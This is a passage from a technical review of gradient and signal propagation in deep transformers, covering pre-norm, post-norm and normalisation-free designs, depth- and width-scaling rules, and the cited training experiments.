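### The APJN of a pre-norm transformer

The residual stream has its own gradient problem, which the averaged partial Jacobian norm (APJN) measures. Alekseev computed it for pre-norm transformers with uniform, unmasked attention and equal overlaps between all pairs of tokens. Here σ_OV² is the product of the variances of the value and output matrices, and it replaces σ_v². Similarly, σ₂₁² is the product of the variances of the two MLP matrices. With a ReLU MLP and no biases, one block changes the stream as follows.

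| Layer | Added to the variance q | Factor on the APJN |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | σ_OV² c | 1 |
| MLP | ½σ₂₁² | 1 + ½σ₂₁²/q |

The 1/q in the last entry is the squared derivative of LayerNorm. Attention has a factor of 1 because its direct contribution is of order 1/T. It still affects the gradient indirectly by increasing the norm of the residual stream, which reduces the MLP's factor in all later blocks.

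With pre-norm the tokens slowly become parallel, so c tends to 1 and each block eventually adds ½σ₂₁² + σ_OV² to the variance. After b blocks, q is about b times this amount, and the MLP's factor is about 1 + ζ/b, with

ζ = ½σ₂₁² / (½σ₂₁² + σ_OV²)

For any weight variances, the product of these factors over many blocks grows as the power law b^ζ, as in a critical network. Without attention, ζ is 1, as in a ReLU residual network without biases, and attention can only lower it.

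#### What the recursion leaves out

Alekseev also derived a fuller version that keeps the coupling between positions. Going backward through an attention layer, it reads

g ← [1 + σ_OV²/(Tq)] g + (σ_OV²/q) γ

γ ← [1 + σ_OV²/q] γ + (σ_OV²/(Tq)) g

The simple recursion drops everything after the 1 in the first line. The APJN starts from unrelated errors at the output, so γ is initially zero and attention creates it only at a rate of 1/T. In a standard vision transformer, γ reaches at most about 1% of g after 128 blocks. When σ_OV is raised to 1.2, the dropped terms are no longer negligible, and Alekseev uses the full recursion.

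With a real loss, the backpropagated errors at different positions may be related. For example, if a classifier uses the average of the final tokens, every position receives the same error and γ equals g from the start. Attention then adds its full σ_OV²/q, and the growth can approach b instead of b^ζ.

Even the full version omits the score path, because Cowsik and colleagues argue that it is of lower order in the width. It also assumes uniform attention weights, which is reasonable for queries and keys at standard initialization but not near entropy collapse.

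### Standard vision-transformer initialisation

Common vision transformers draw every weight with a standard deviation of 0.02. At width 768, multiplying by √768 gives 0.55 for each matrix whose input has the model's width. The second MLP matrix reads from a layer four times as wide, so its value is 1.11. This leads to

- σ_OV² = 0.094
- ½σ₂₁² = 0.189

The second number is exactly twice the first, because the wider layer contributes a factor of four and ReLU a factor of one half. Therefore ζ = 2/3 (about 0.66 if the σ values are rounded first), and it does not depend on the width or the 0.02. The asymptotic law predicts that the squared gradient grows by a factor of about 5 over 12 blocks and about 25 over 128.

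Those estimates come from the large-depth formula, which ignores the starting variance. Iterating the recursion from q = 0.5 and p = 0.25, values typical of the images in Alekseev's tests, gives a factor of about 4 over 12 blocks and 21 over 128. By either method, a pre-norm transformer amplifies gradients only mildly, even at ten times the usual depth.

Alekseev compared the theory with measurements on a 128-block network that used ReLU instead of the model's usual GELU. The theory agreed closely with measurements on artificial inputs with equal overlaps. CIFAR-100 images do not have equal overlaps, yet the predictions for the middle and deep blocks were typically within 25% of the measured values. Fluctuations between tokens shrink with depth, which brings the later blocks closer to the theory's assumptions. Agreement was worst for σ_OV = 1.2. The first few blocks determine the overall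 scale in pre-norm networks, and the theory also missed this scale when it was measured forward from the input.

### Replacing LayerNorm with tanh or erf

LayerNorm computes statistics over each token's whole vector. In 2025 Zhu and colleagues proposed replacing it with Dynamic Tanh (DyT), which applies tanh(αh) to each entry h separately, where α is a trainable number. Dynamic erf (Derf), proposed later that year, uses erf(αh) instead.

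As in residual networks without attention, the variance q still grows in proportion to depth, but the gradient grows faster than with LayerNorm. For Derf, the factor that replaces 1/q is

4α² / (π √(1 + 4α²q))

which falls only as 1/√q. The network is therefore subcritical, and the APJN grows as the stretched exponential e^(√(b/λ)). The constant λ depends on the weights:

1/λ = C² σ₂₁⁴ / (½σ₂₁² + σ_OV² p̃)

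where C is 2α/π for Derf, and p̃ is the limiting overlap of two tokens after the nonlinearity. In these networks the tokens do not become parallel. With standard vision-transformer weights and α = 1, their similarity tends to about 0.66, p̃ is 0.46 and 1/λ is about 0.25. The table includes a slowly varying factor, b^(−1/(8λ)), that Alekseev derived for the stretched exponential.

| Blocks | Pre-norm | Derf, α = 1 |
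|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 5 |
| 36 | 11 | 18 |
| 128 | 25 | 240 |
| 1,000 | 100 | about 6 million |

By this measure, the two designs are indistinguishable at the usual depth of 12 blocks, but changing the weight scale separates them even at that depth. Doubling the standard deviation of every MLP, value and output weight leaves ζ at 2/3 but multiplies 1/λ by 16, so the exponent √(b/λ) quadruples.

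The final normalisation layer widens the gap because a final LayerNorm multiplies the squared gradient by 1/q, while a final erf multiplies it by the larger factor above. At 128 blocks with α = 1, this increases the Derf gradient by roughly another factor of four.

A smaller α reduces the amplification, because the branches receive smaller inputs, and it also delays saturation. *Normalization-free transformers are subcritical* shows that the gradient grows exponentially until saturation, though at a low rate. With α = 0.3 and standard weights, the rate is about 2% per block at first. The deeper the network, the smaller α must be to match the pre-norm gradient.

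#### Training tests on CIFAR-100

Alekseev trained vision transformers with pre-norm and with Derf on CIFAR-100 and varied one setting at a time.

- *Depth.* After 20 epochs, Derf networks did worse the deeper they were, and beyond some depth they failed to train. A smaller initial α moved this limit to greater depths. Pre-norm networks learned at about the same speed at every depth tested.
- *Weight scale.* At 12 blocks, Derf networks with a large α became unstable as the weights grew. Pre-norm trained at up to four times the standard scale. Alekseev left the query and key weights unchanged here to avoid entropy collapse.
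- *Learning rate.* Derf networks with a large α improved with a smaller learning rate or a longer warm-up, a period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises gradually. The smaller rate had the stronger effect.
- *Very small α.* Starting at α = 0.1 was stable but slowed learning considerably, probably because the branches then add little to the stream.

All these trends fit the theory, but gradient amplification does not fully determine how fast a network learns. At 12 blocks, the measured amplification of pre-norm was close to that of Derf with α between 0.9 and 1.3. Yet Derf learned more slowly than pre-norm with α = 0.8, at about the same speed with α = 0.6, and faster with α = 0.4.

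Alekseev also ran each configuration only once and stopped most runs after 10 to 20 epochs, whereas full training on this data set can take hundreds. The results show where large instabilities occur for one data set and one type of model, but not which design reaches the better final accuracy.

### Post-norm and the residual path

A post-norm layer computes LayerNorm(x + branch), so the derivative of LayerNorm multiplies the entire backpropagated gradient, including the part that passes through the residual connection.

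The input x has variance 1. If the branch adds B, the sum has variance 1 + B, and LayerNorm multiplies the squared gradient by 1/(1 + B). For a ReLU MLP without biases, B is ½σ₂₁² and the layer's derivative contributes 1 + ½σ₂₁², so the two cancel exactly. For attention they do not. It adds σ_OV²c to the variance but almost nothing to the gradient when the errors at different positions are unrelated. One block therefore multiplies the squared gradient by

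1/(1 + σ_OV² c)

which is below 1 whenever the tokens have a positive similarity. With parallel tokens and standard vision-transformer weights, this factor is 0.91. Over 12 blocks the squared gradient drops to about a third, and over 128 blocks to about a hundred-thousandth. With σ_OV² = 1 it halves at every block.

Errors that all positions share are better preserved, because attention passes them on. Their factor in the attention layer is (1 + σ_OV²)/(1 + σ_OV²c), which tends to 1 as the tokens align. A deep post-norm network therefore loses the part of the gradient that differs between positions, which it would need to make the tokens distinct again. The calculation agrees with the ordered phase that Doshi and colleagues measured in a post-norm vision transformer.

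### Learning-rate warm-up and the move to pre-norm

The original 2017 transformer used post-norm and needed learning-rate warm-up. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) used mean-field theory to investigate why. They set the query and key weights to zero, which makes attention uniform, and bounded the gradient of the last MLP's weights. For post-norm, the bound is of order N√(ln N) at any depth. For pre-norm, it is smaller by a factor of √L, because the variance of the residual stream grows linearly with depth and the final LayerNorm divides the gradient by the square root of that variance.

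Their measurements supported both results. In translation models with 6 to 14 layers, the last MLP's gradient norm with post-norm was about 1.6 regardless of the number of layers, while with pre-norm it shrank as the number of layers increased. Within a six-layer model, the post-norm gradients shrank from the output toward the input, while the pre-norm gradients were nearly the same size in every layer. The pre-norm result is compatible with the power law b^ζ, which changes the gradient norm by less than a factor of two over six blocks.

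Xiong and colleagues then tested the practical consequence on German-to-English translation. With Adam, post-norm reached a BLEU score of about 34 after a warm-up of 4,000 steps, but only 8.45 without warm-up. With a warm-up of 500 steps, it scored 31.2 at one maximum learning rate and 2.8 at twice that rate. Pre-norm reached about 34 without any warm-up, and was nearly as good after nine epochs as post-norm was after fifteen.

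They propose that the large gradients near the output make big early steps unstable. Adam complicates this explanation because it cancels any constant factor in a gradient, so its steps have a similar size whether the gradient is large or small. But a step of a given size changes the loss more where the gradient is larger, so the instability can remain. SGD also needed the warm-up, which suggests that Adam alone does not cause the problem.

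Pre-norm is more stable, but *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) reports that post-norm, once it converges, usually outperforms pre-norm. The survey also cites an analysis that found no gradient imbalance in post-norm encoders. The factor 1/(1 + σ_OV²c) allows for balanced gradients, because it stays close to 1 in networks of moderate depth if the value and output weights are small or the tokens are still distinct.

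### How post-norm networks collapse during training

A gradient that is adequate at initialisation can still vanish during training. In *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained 48-layer post-norm language models of width 512 on web text, using RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. At a maximum learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴, training was stable for all 40,000 steps. At 8 × 10⁻⁴, the loss rose sharply around step 2,644, and the token similarity in the last layer jumped at the same time.

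In their explanation, causal attention first makes the tokens similar in the forward pass, faster in post-norm than in pre-norm. Once the tokens are nearly identical, weight updates tend to lengthen the vectors that enter the normalisation. If the variance of these vectors is q, normalisation multiplies the length of the gradient by at most 1/√q. The attention or MLP layer can enlarge the gradient and compensate, so the overall effect on the gradient depends on the product of the two factors.

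Suppose q has grown to 9 in a post-norm network and each sublayer enlarges the gradient by a factor of 2. LayerNorm multiplies the gradient by 1/√q = 1/3, so the combined factor is 2/3. A 48-layer network applies this factor 96 times, once for each attention and MLP sublayer, and only about 10⁻¹⁷ of the gradient would reach the input. In a pre-norm network, the same growth in q would weaken the gradient only through the branches, and the residual connection would still pass it back unchanged.

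Wang and colleagues measured both factors in the collapsing run. The enlargement by the layers rose but stayed below 2.5, and the shrinkage from normalisation outweighed it in most layers, though visibly not in the first attention layer. Within about ten steps, the gradients fell by orders of magnitude in the early layers but changed much less in the later ones.

A fully collapsed network predicts the same next-token distribution at every position. Its loss is lowest when it predicts each token in proportion to its frequency in the data. The collapsed runs stayed near this loss, including three at higher learning rates. Wang and colleagues also proved that the weight gradients in the collapsed layers are exactly zero at this solution, so neither these layers nor the early ones receive a useful signal for recovery.

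The theorem about shrinking gradients assumes that the tokens are already identical, so it explains why the collapse persists but not what starts it. Wang and colleagues say they cannot explain why the similarity jumps at a particular step. Initialisation alone does not determine whether the collapse occurs, since the same model trained stably at the lower learning rate.

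## Initialisation rules and design changes drawn from the theory

Rank collapse and exploding gradients each come from a particular term in the update equations, which a designer can change. Caesar's Crinit does this for narrow plain networks by choosing the variances. In transformers, a designer can also adjust the strength of the residual branches, the activation function, the attention weights and the learning rate of each group of weights.

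### Residual branches scaled by one over the square root of depth

A branch factor τ of about 1/√L keeps the growth of signals and gradients bounded at any depth L. Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Get Stable*, built a complete recipe on this rule and called it DeepScaleLM. Each attention or MLP sublayer computes

z ← √(1 − τ²) z + τ · branch(z), with τ² = 2/L

If the branch output has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with z, the sum has variance (1 − τ²) + τ² = 1 in every layer.

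The weights must therefore give every branch an output variance of 1. For a ReLU MLP with a hidden layer four times the model width N, the output variance is 2N²v²/ρ, where v is the variance of a single weight in both matrices and ρ is the probability that dropout keeps an activation. Setting this to 1 gives v = √(ρ/2)/N. For nearly uniform attention, the output variance is σ_OV² c/ρ, where c is the token similarity, so σ_OV² must equal ρ/c. Kedia and colleagues compute c layer by layer. It is already above zero at the input because words repeat. For a BERT-style model with a vocabulary of 30,000, their formula gives an input similarity of about 0.23, so σ_OV² must be about 4 in the first layer and can fall as the tokens align. For most experiments, they used a simpler version that gives the value and output matrices the same variances as the MLP matrices.

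The rule also limits rank collapse. Each attention sublayer multiplies 1 − c by at least 1 − 2/L, so L layers of attention leave at least about 14% (e⁻²) of the initial difference. Kedia and colleagues also propose dropout, which keeps c below 1 at any depth. But dropout makes tokens differ through random masks rather than content, and it reduced the trainable depth of plain networks.

The main test compared post-norm BERT-style models with nearly equal numbers of weights. The table shows their perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on unseen text, where lower is better.

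| Layers × width | 12 × 1,024 | 48 × 512 | 192 × 256 | 768 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard post-norm | 14.2 | 14.8 | 17.2 | diverged |
| DeepScaleLM | 15.5 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 18.4 |

The 192-layer model also beat a standard 24-layer model that had twice as many weights and reached 13.2. Kedia and colleagues write about training models with 1,000 layers, but the deepest model in their main comparisons has 768. It trained, unlike the standard model, but it was the worst of the four DeepScaleLM models. Its width of 128 may have been too narrow.

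The gains were smaller for GPT-style models, which predict the next token. With pre-norm, perplexity fell from 11.6 for the standard 12-layer model to 11.2 for a 48-layer DeepScaleLM model. With post-norm, DeepScaleLM lowered perplexity from 12.7 to 11.5 at 12 layers and reached 11.7 at 48 layers, so the improvement came from the scaling, not the extra depth.

### Reshaped activation functions

Residual connections slow the loss of similarity information, but a designer can also change the similarity map itself. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (Martens, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) does this with Deep Kernel Shaping, a method that scales and shifts the input and output of each activation function. The weights and biases could absorb these changes, so the network can still represent the same set of functions.

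The similarity map F of the whole network gives the similarity of two outputs as a function of the similarity of their inputs. For similarities between 0 and 1, its graph curves upward and ends at F(1) = 1, so its value at 0 and its slope s at 1 are enough to bound it. If F(0) = 0, the graph lies below the line F(c) = c and above its tangent at c = 1. With s = 1.5, for example, two inputs with similarity 0.5 end with a similarity between 0.25 and 0.5, whatever the depth.

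In a plain chain of identical layers, F is the single-layer map f applied L times. Shifting the activations to have zero mean makes f(0) = 0, which removes the jump from 0 to 0.318 that ordinary ReLU causes. The slopes at c = 1 multiply, so the slope per layer must be χ₁ = s^(1/L), or 1.004 for 100 layers and s = 1.5. Such a network lies just on the chaotic side of the edge, and deeper networks must lie closer to it. A slope of exactly 1 would make every layer linear. Martens and colleagues treat excessive linearity as a separate failure, because the weights would have to move very far before the network behaved nonlinearly.

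They tested the method on image classification with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Residual networks without normalisation trained with SGD about as fast as standard ones, but were slightly less accurate on new images. Networks without residual connections reached similar speeds only with a stronger optimiser such as K-FAC, which uses an estimate of the loss's curvature to choose each step. K-FAC was not enough without the reshaping, even when combined with earlier initialisation methods. The reshaping also made unpromising activation functions usable, including the logistic sigmoid.

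### Attention weights designed layer by layer

Deep Kernel Shaping does not carry over to attention, because the similarity of two tokens after an attention layer depends on the whole sequence. He, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, chose the desired similarities first and then worked out which attention weights produce them.

Without residual connections and MLPs, L attention layers multiply the matrix of input tokens by A(L) ⋯ A(1). With orthogonal value and output matrices, nothing else changes the tokens' similarities. Let S(ℓ) be the table of similarities wanted after layer ℓ, and write it as G(ℓ)G(ℓ)ᵀ, where G(ℓ) has zeros above the diagonal. The choice

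A(ℓ) = G(ℓ) G(ℓ−1)⁻¹

makes all intermediate factors cancel in the product. The zeros above the diagonal also mean that no token attends to later ones, as causal attention requires.

Two perpendicular tokens x₁ and x₂ of equal length reach a similarity of 0.6 after one layer if the first stays as it is and the second becomes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, which has the same length because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Raising the similarity from 0.6 to 0.8 in the next layer needs weights of 0.35 and 0.75. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 would need weights of −0.47 and 1.33, and softmax cannot produce a negative weight. The similarities can therefore only rise with depth, and the method spreads a limited rise over all the layers.

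The targets came in two forms. In the uniform version, all pairs of tokens have the same similarity, which rises to 0.8 in the last layer. In the exponential version, tokens d positions apart have similarity e^(−γd), with γ falling to 0.005. Tokens 100 positions apart then end with a similarity of 0.61 and tokens 1,000 apart with less than 0.01, so the vectors carry information about position.

Standard attention can produce these weights with small changes. Softmax weights add up to 1, but 0.6 and 0.8 add up to 1.4, so a fixed factor of 1.4 multiplies the output for that token. A fixed bias, equal to the logarithm of the weights divided by that factor, is added to the scores. The query weights start at zero, so the bias alone determines the attention weights until training begins.

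He and colleagues trained causal transformers with 36 blocks on Wikipedia text. Without residual connections, the standard design stayed at a training loss of about 7.5, even with LayerNorm and reshaped activations. The exponential and uniform versions reached 2.79 and 2.99 without residual connections or LayerNorm. On the larger C4 web-text dataset, the exponential version without either component needed about five times as many steps to match a standard pre-norm transformer.

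When only LayerNorm was removed and the residual connections were kept, the exponential version trained as fast as the standard pre-norm model, and both had a perplexity of 24.7 after 50,000 steps. Standard attention with rescaled residual connections and no LayerNorm reached 25.1, so most of that result did not depend on the new attention weights. Alekseev's normalisation-free networks, which replace LayerNorm with tanh or erf, also keep the residual connections.

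If residual connections only preserved the signal at initialisation, a well-designed network without them should learn equally fast. In these experiments it learns, but more slowly, so residual connections must also help the optimiser in some other way. The gap in training speed between convolutional networks with and without them supports this, since it disappears with K-FAC.

### Attention close to the identity

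Noci, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Shaped Transformer*, looked for an attention layer that changes the tokens only slightly, so that depth and width can grow together as in the stochastic differential equation for plain networks. Expanding softmax for small scores gives

A_ts ≈ 1/T + (a_ts − ā_t)/T

where ā_t is the average score in the row. The term 1/T causes the trouble. It does not depend on the size of the scores, so it changes the similarity by a finite amount in each layer however small the scores are. Shaped attention subtracts it and adds the identity matrix I:

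A = I + softmax(a/(θ√N)) − 1/T

Here θ is a constant. The extra division by √N makes the random change per layer of order 1/√N, as that equation requires. The matrix I lets each token attend mainly to itself. A residual connection with constant branch factor τ surrounds the layer.

The resulting equation for the overlaps has a systematic part and a random part. Suppose all tokens have the same variance q and all pairs the same overlap p. In a long sequence, the systematic part then multiplies both q and p at the rate

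(τ²/θ²)(q − p)²/T

per unit of ℓ/N. Their ratio c does not change, so only the random fluctuations and the MLPs still align the tokens. For the MLP layers, τ² multiplies the systematic and the random part alike. An MLP network with τ² = 1/8 and a depth-to-width ratio of 0.75 therefore evolves like one without residual connections at a ratio of 0.09.

Since the growth rate of q depends on the square of q − p, a very large signal can grow without bound. Noci and colleagues could trigger this only with inputs about ten times their normal length and a large τ. In simulations with 150 layers of width 200, shaped attention kept the tokens distinct, while pre-norm helped only slightly. In untrained causal networks given computer code as input, the gradients of the query weights stayed stable with depth, whereas in post-norm networks they vanished. In a short training test, the shaped transformer,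 which had no LayerNorm, learned about as fast as well-tuned standard transformers. Giorlandino and Goldt object that removing LayerNorm leaves q free to grow, which brings the network closer to entropy collapse.

### Subtracting the mean value

Giorlandino and Goldt keep LayerNorm and make only one change, which they call gain-controlled attention. The layer subtracts the mean value vector of the sequence from its output:

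y_t = Σ_s A_ts W_V x_s − (1/T) Σ_s W_V x_s

The subtraction removes the part that all tokens share. With residual strength α, the updates become

q ← σ_v²(q − p)Y + α²q

p ← α²p

In standard attention, both lines contain an additional term, σ_v²p, which makes the tokens alike. Without this term, attention leaves their similarity unchanged below β_c, where Y is close to 0.

In the worked example of a post-norm block with an input similarity of 0.10, a standard block raises the similarity to 0.34 and a gain-controlled block raises it to 0.28. The ReLU MLP causes all of the increase in the gain-controlled block. After 60 blocks the standard network has collapsed, while the gain-controlled network has a similarity of about 0.98, because the MLP shrinks the gap between the similarity and 1 only as a power of depth.

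The change has a drawback. When attention is uniform, the two sums in the same formula cancel, so the layer contributes nothing and its value weights get no gradient. Small initial scores make attention nearly uniform, so the layer has to start learning mainly through its queries and keys.

Giorlandino and Goldt trained a 30-layer BERT-style model with one head and width 480 on TinyStories for half an epoch. The gain-controlled version learned in a setting where standard attention failed. They call the experiment preliminary and recommend larger ones. *Mind the Gap* had earlier explored the same subtraction as a way to remove the largest eigenvalue of the attention matrix. It found that the subtraction prevents collapse within one layer, but that repeated multiplication by random matrices still reduces the rank with depth, even if the attention matrix is the identity.

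### Variances and learning rates at different widths

The rules so far concern depth. Dinan and colleagues asked how the initial variances and the learning rates must change as a transformer's width N grows. In their scheme, the query, key, value, attention-output and first MLP matrices have weights with a variance of a constant divided by N. The second MLP matrix takes its input from a layer that is usually four times as wide, so its weights have a variance of a constant divided by 4N.

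Word embeddings are an exception, with a variance that does not depend on N. Each neuron in a hidden layer sums N terms, but a word selects one vector from the embedding table, so there is no sum to compensate for. Many language models reuse this table to turn the final vectors into predictions. That step does sum N terms, so the model has to multiply the result by 1/√N.

The common practice of drawing every weight with a standard deviation of 0.02 does not follow this scheme. It corresponds to a constant of 0.31 at width 768 and 1.64 at width 4,096. For the value and output matrices together, σ_OV² rises from 0.09 to 2.7, so the squared size of the attention branches becomes about 30 times as large.

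Dinan and colleagues derived the learning rates from the mean squared gradients of each group of weights. If the output weights have variance 1/N, the derivative of an output with respect to one hidden neuron is of order 1/√N, and so is its derivative with respect to each of the N² weights in a hidden matrix. An SGD step changes each weight by the learning rate η times its gradient, so it changes the output by about η · N² · (1/N) = ηN. For this change to stay the same at every width, η must fall as 1/N. Adam and AdamW move each weight by about η whatever the size of its gradient, which changes the output by about η · N² · (1/√N), so η must fall as N^(−3/2). A word uses only N embedding weights, so embeddings need a learning rate N times that of a hidden matrix under all three optimisers.

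### Weights that barely move and features that change

With these learning rates, the network's output changes at the same speed at any width, but its hidden layers change more slowly as width grows. One SGD step changes a hidden pre-activation by η times an error of order 1/√N times a sum of N squared activations. With η proportional to 1/N, this change is of order 1/√N and vanishes at infinite width. Training then adjusts the output through many tiny changes. In this regime, often called lazy training, the neural tangent kernel stays constant and the statistics at initialisation remain valid throughout training, but the hidden layers learn no new features.

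In 2020, Greg Yang and Edward Hu proposed a different choice, maximal-update scaling. It reduces the variance of the output weights from 1/N to 1/N² and raises the hidden layers' learning rates to match. The output then depends less on each hidden neuron, so each neuron must change more to have the same effect. The table shows how the quantities for a hidden matrix scale with width.

| | Neural-tangent scaling | Maximal-update scaling |
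|---|---|---|
| Variance of the output weights | 1/N | 1/N² |
| Learning rate, SGD | 1/N | constant |
| Learning rate, Adam | 1/N^(3/2) | 1/N |
| Change of a hidden pre-activation per step | 1/√N | constant |

Because the features change by the same amount at every width, the best learning rate, once rescaled, should also be about the same. Yang and others used this in 2021 to tune small models and reuse the settings on large ones. The rule covers only width, and when Kedia and colleagues applied it to post-norm models with 96 and 192 layers, both diverged.

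### A mean-field theory of training

For networks that learn features, the overlaps q and p also depend on the training step. Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, used dynamical mean-field theory, which physicists had applied to recurrent networks. The theory tracks the mean product of the residual stream's entries for two tokens at two training steps, and the corresponding products of the gradients. In the limit of large size, every neuron follows its own random path, and the statistics of these paths depend only on those averages. The averages come from the paths, so one must solve for both together. The result is exact for SGD with a fixed number of steps, but for Adam the paper relies on rough scaling arguments.

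The theory makes different predictions depending on which part of the transformer grows.

- *Wider heads.* Training stays stable in the limit only if the layer divides the dot products by the head's width instead of its square root. All heads then learn the same thing, and a layer with many heads acts like a layer with one. In vision transformers trained for 2,500 steps, the differences between heads shrank with their width under this scaling but not under the usual one.
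- *More heads of fixed width.* The heads stay different from each other during training, and their average becomes predictable. This extends to training what Hron and colleagues showed for random networks.
- *More layers.* The limit depends on the branch factor τ.

Scaling the residual branches by τ involves a trade-off that an analysis of initialisation alone does not show. The random outputs of L branches add up like a random walk, to a size of τ√L. Changes from training tend to add up in one direction, so each layer needs to contribute only about 1/L of the total. With τ = 1/√L, a contribution of 1/L is a relative change of only 1/√L in the branch's output, so the weights in each block barely change in a very deep network. With τ = 1/L, the relative change is of order 1, but the random branches together contribute almost nothing at initialisation.

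| Branch factor τ | Variance added by all random branches | Relative change within a block | Learning rate, SGD | Learning rate, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√L | constant | 1/√L | constant | 1/√L |
| 1/L | 1/L | constant | L | constant |

The factor τ = 1/√L is best for the initial signal, but it prevents attention layers from learning when head width and depth both go to infinity. In that limit, the attention scores stay at zero throughout training, so each layer only averages the tokens.

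Bordelon and colleagues tested the scaling τ ∝ 1/L on language models trained on C4 with Adam for 10,000 steps, starting from a base model of 4 layers with 8 heads of width 8. Adding heads and widening them both lowered the loss, and widening helped considerably more when the dot products were divided by the square root of the head width. Adding layers brought little or no improvement. In image models, a 64-layer network learned more slowly at first than a 4-layer one, as the vanishing initial signal would suggest, but ended with similar features.

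At practical depths, the conflict is milder than in the limit, because 1/√L is still 7% at 192 layers. In Kedia and colleagues' comparison at that depth, τ² proportional to 1/L gave a perplexity of 12.9, compared with 14.4 for an older scheme with τ² proportional to L^(−1.5) and 15.9 for one with τ² proportional to 1/L². The schemes also differ in their constants, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the exponent, but it favours τ² proportional to 1/L for networks of a few hundred layers.

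### How much of the initial state survives

Some predictions for random weights remain accurate long after training starts. In a pre-norm language model with 64 layers and 30 billion weights, Kedia and colleagues found that after 150,000 training steps the gradients still grew toward the input along the curve predicted at initialisation. In a 48-layer model, the variance of the residual stream still increased in proportion to depth after 100,000 steps.

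The assumption that a branch's output is uncorrelated with the stream holds less well. Kedia and colleagues always found a positive correlation between the two, and the 2026 paper on norm-agnostic residual networks reports the same alignment early in training. With correlation r, the variance after one sublayer is about 1 + 2rτ instead of 1. Over L layers, the logarithm of the total growth is proportional to rτL, which increases as √L for τ = 1/√L and stays bounded only for τ = 1/L. The models with τ² = 2/L nevertheless converged, and their final variance did not exceed 30 even with 768 layers. With a constant τ² of 0.1, the gradients vanished toward the input after 50,000 steps.

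Large models mostly get their depth scaling from pre-norm, which Dinan and colleagues describe as the more standard placement. The residual stream grows with depth, which weakens later branches without an explicit scaling factor. Kedia and colleagues use this weakening to explain why removing almost half of the layers of Llama-2-70B, an 80-layer pre-norm model, barely affects its question-answering accuracy if the deeper layers are the ones removed. Several large models also scale their attention scores with context length.

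More recent designs let the network set the strength of its branches during training. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies each attention head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the token's normalised vector by a linear map and a sigmoid. This is meant to reduce attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of the attention regardless of their content. The gate does not change the softmax weights, so it acts as a learned branch factor for each head and token. If the gate's weights start near zero, its value starts near 1/2, and the attention branch adds about a quarter of its usual variance to the stream.
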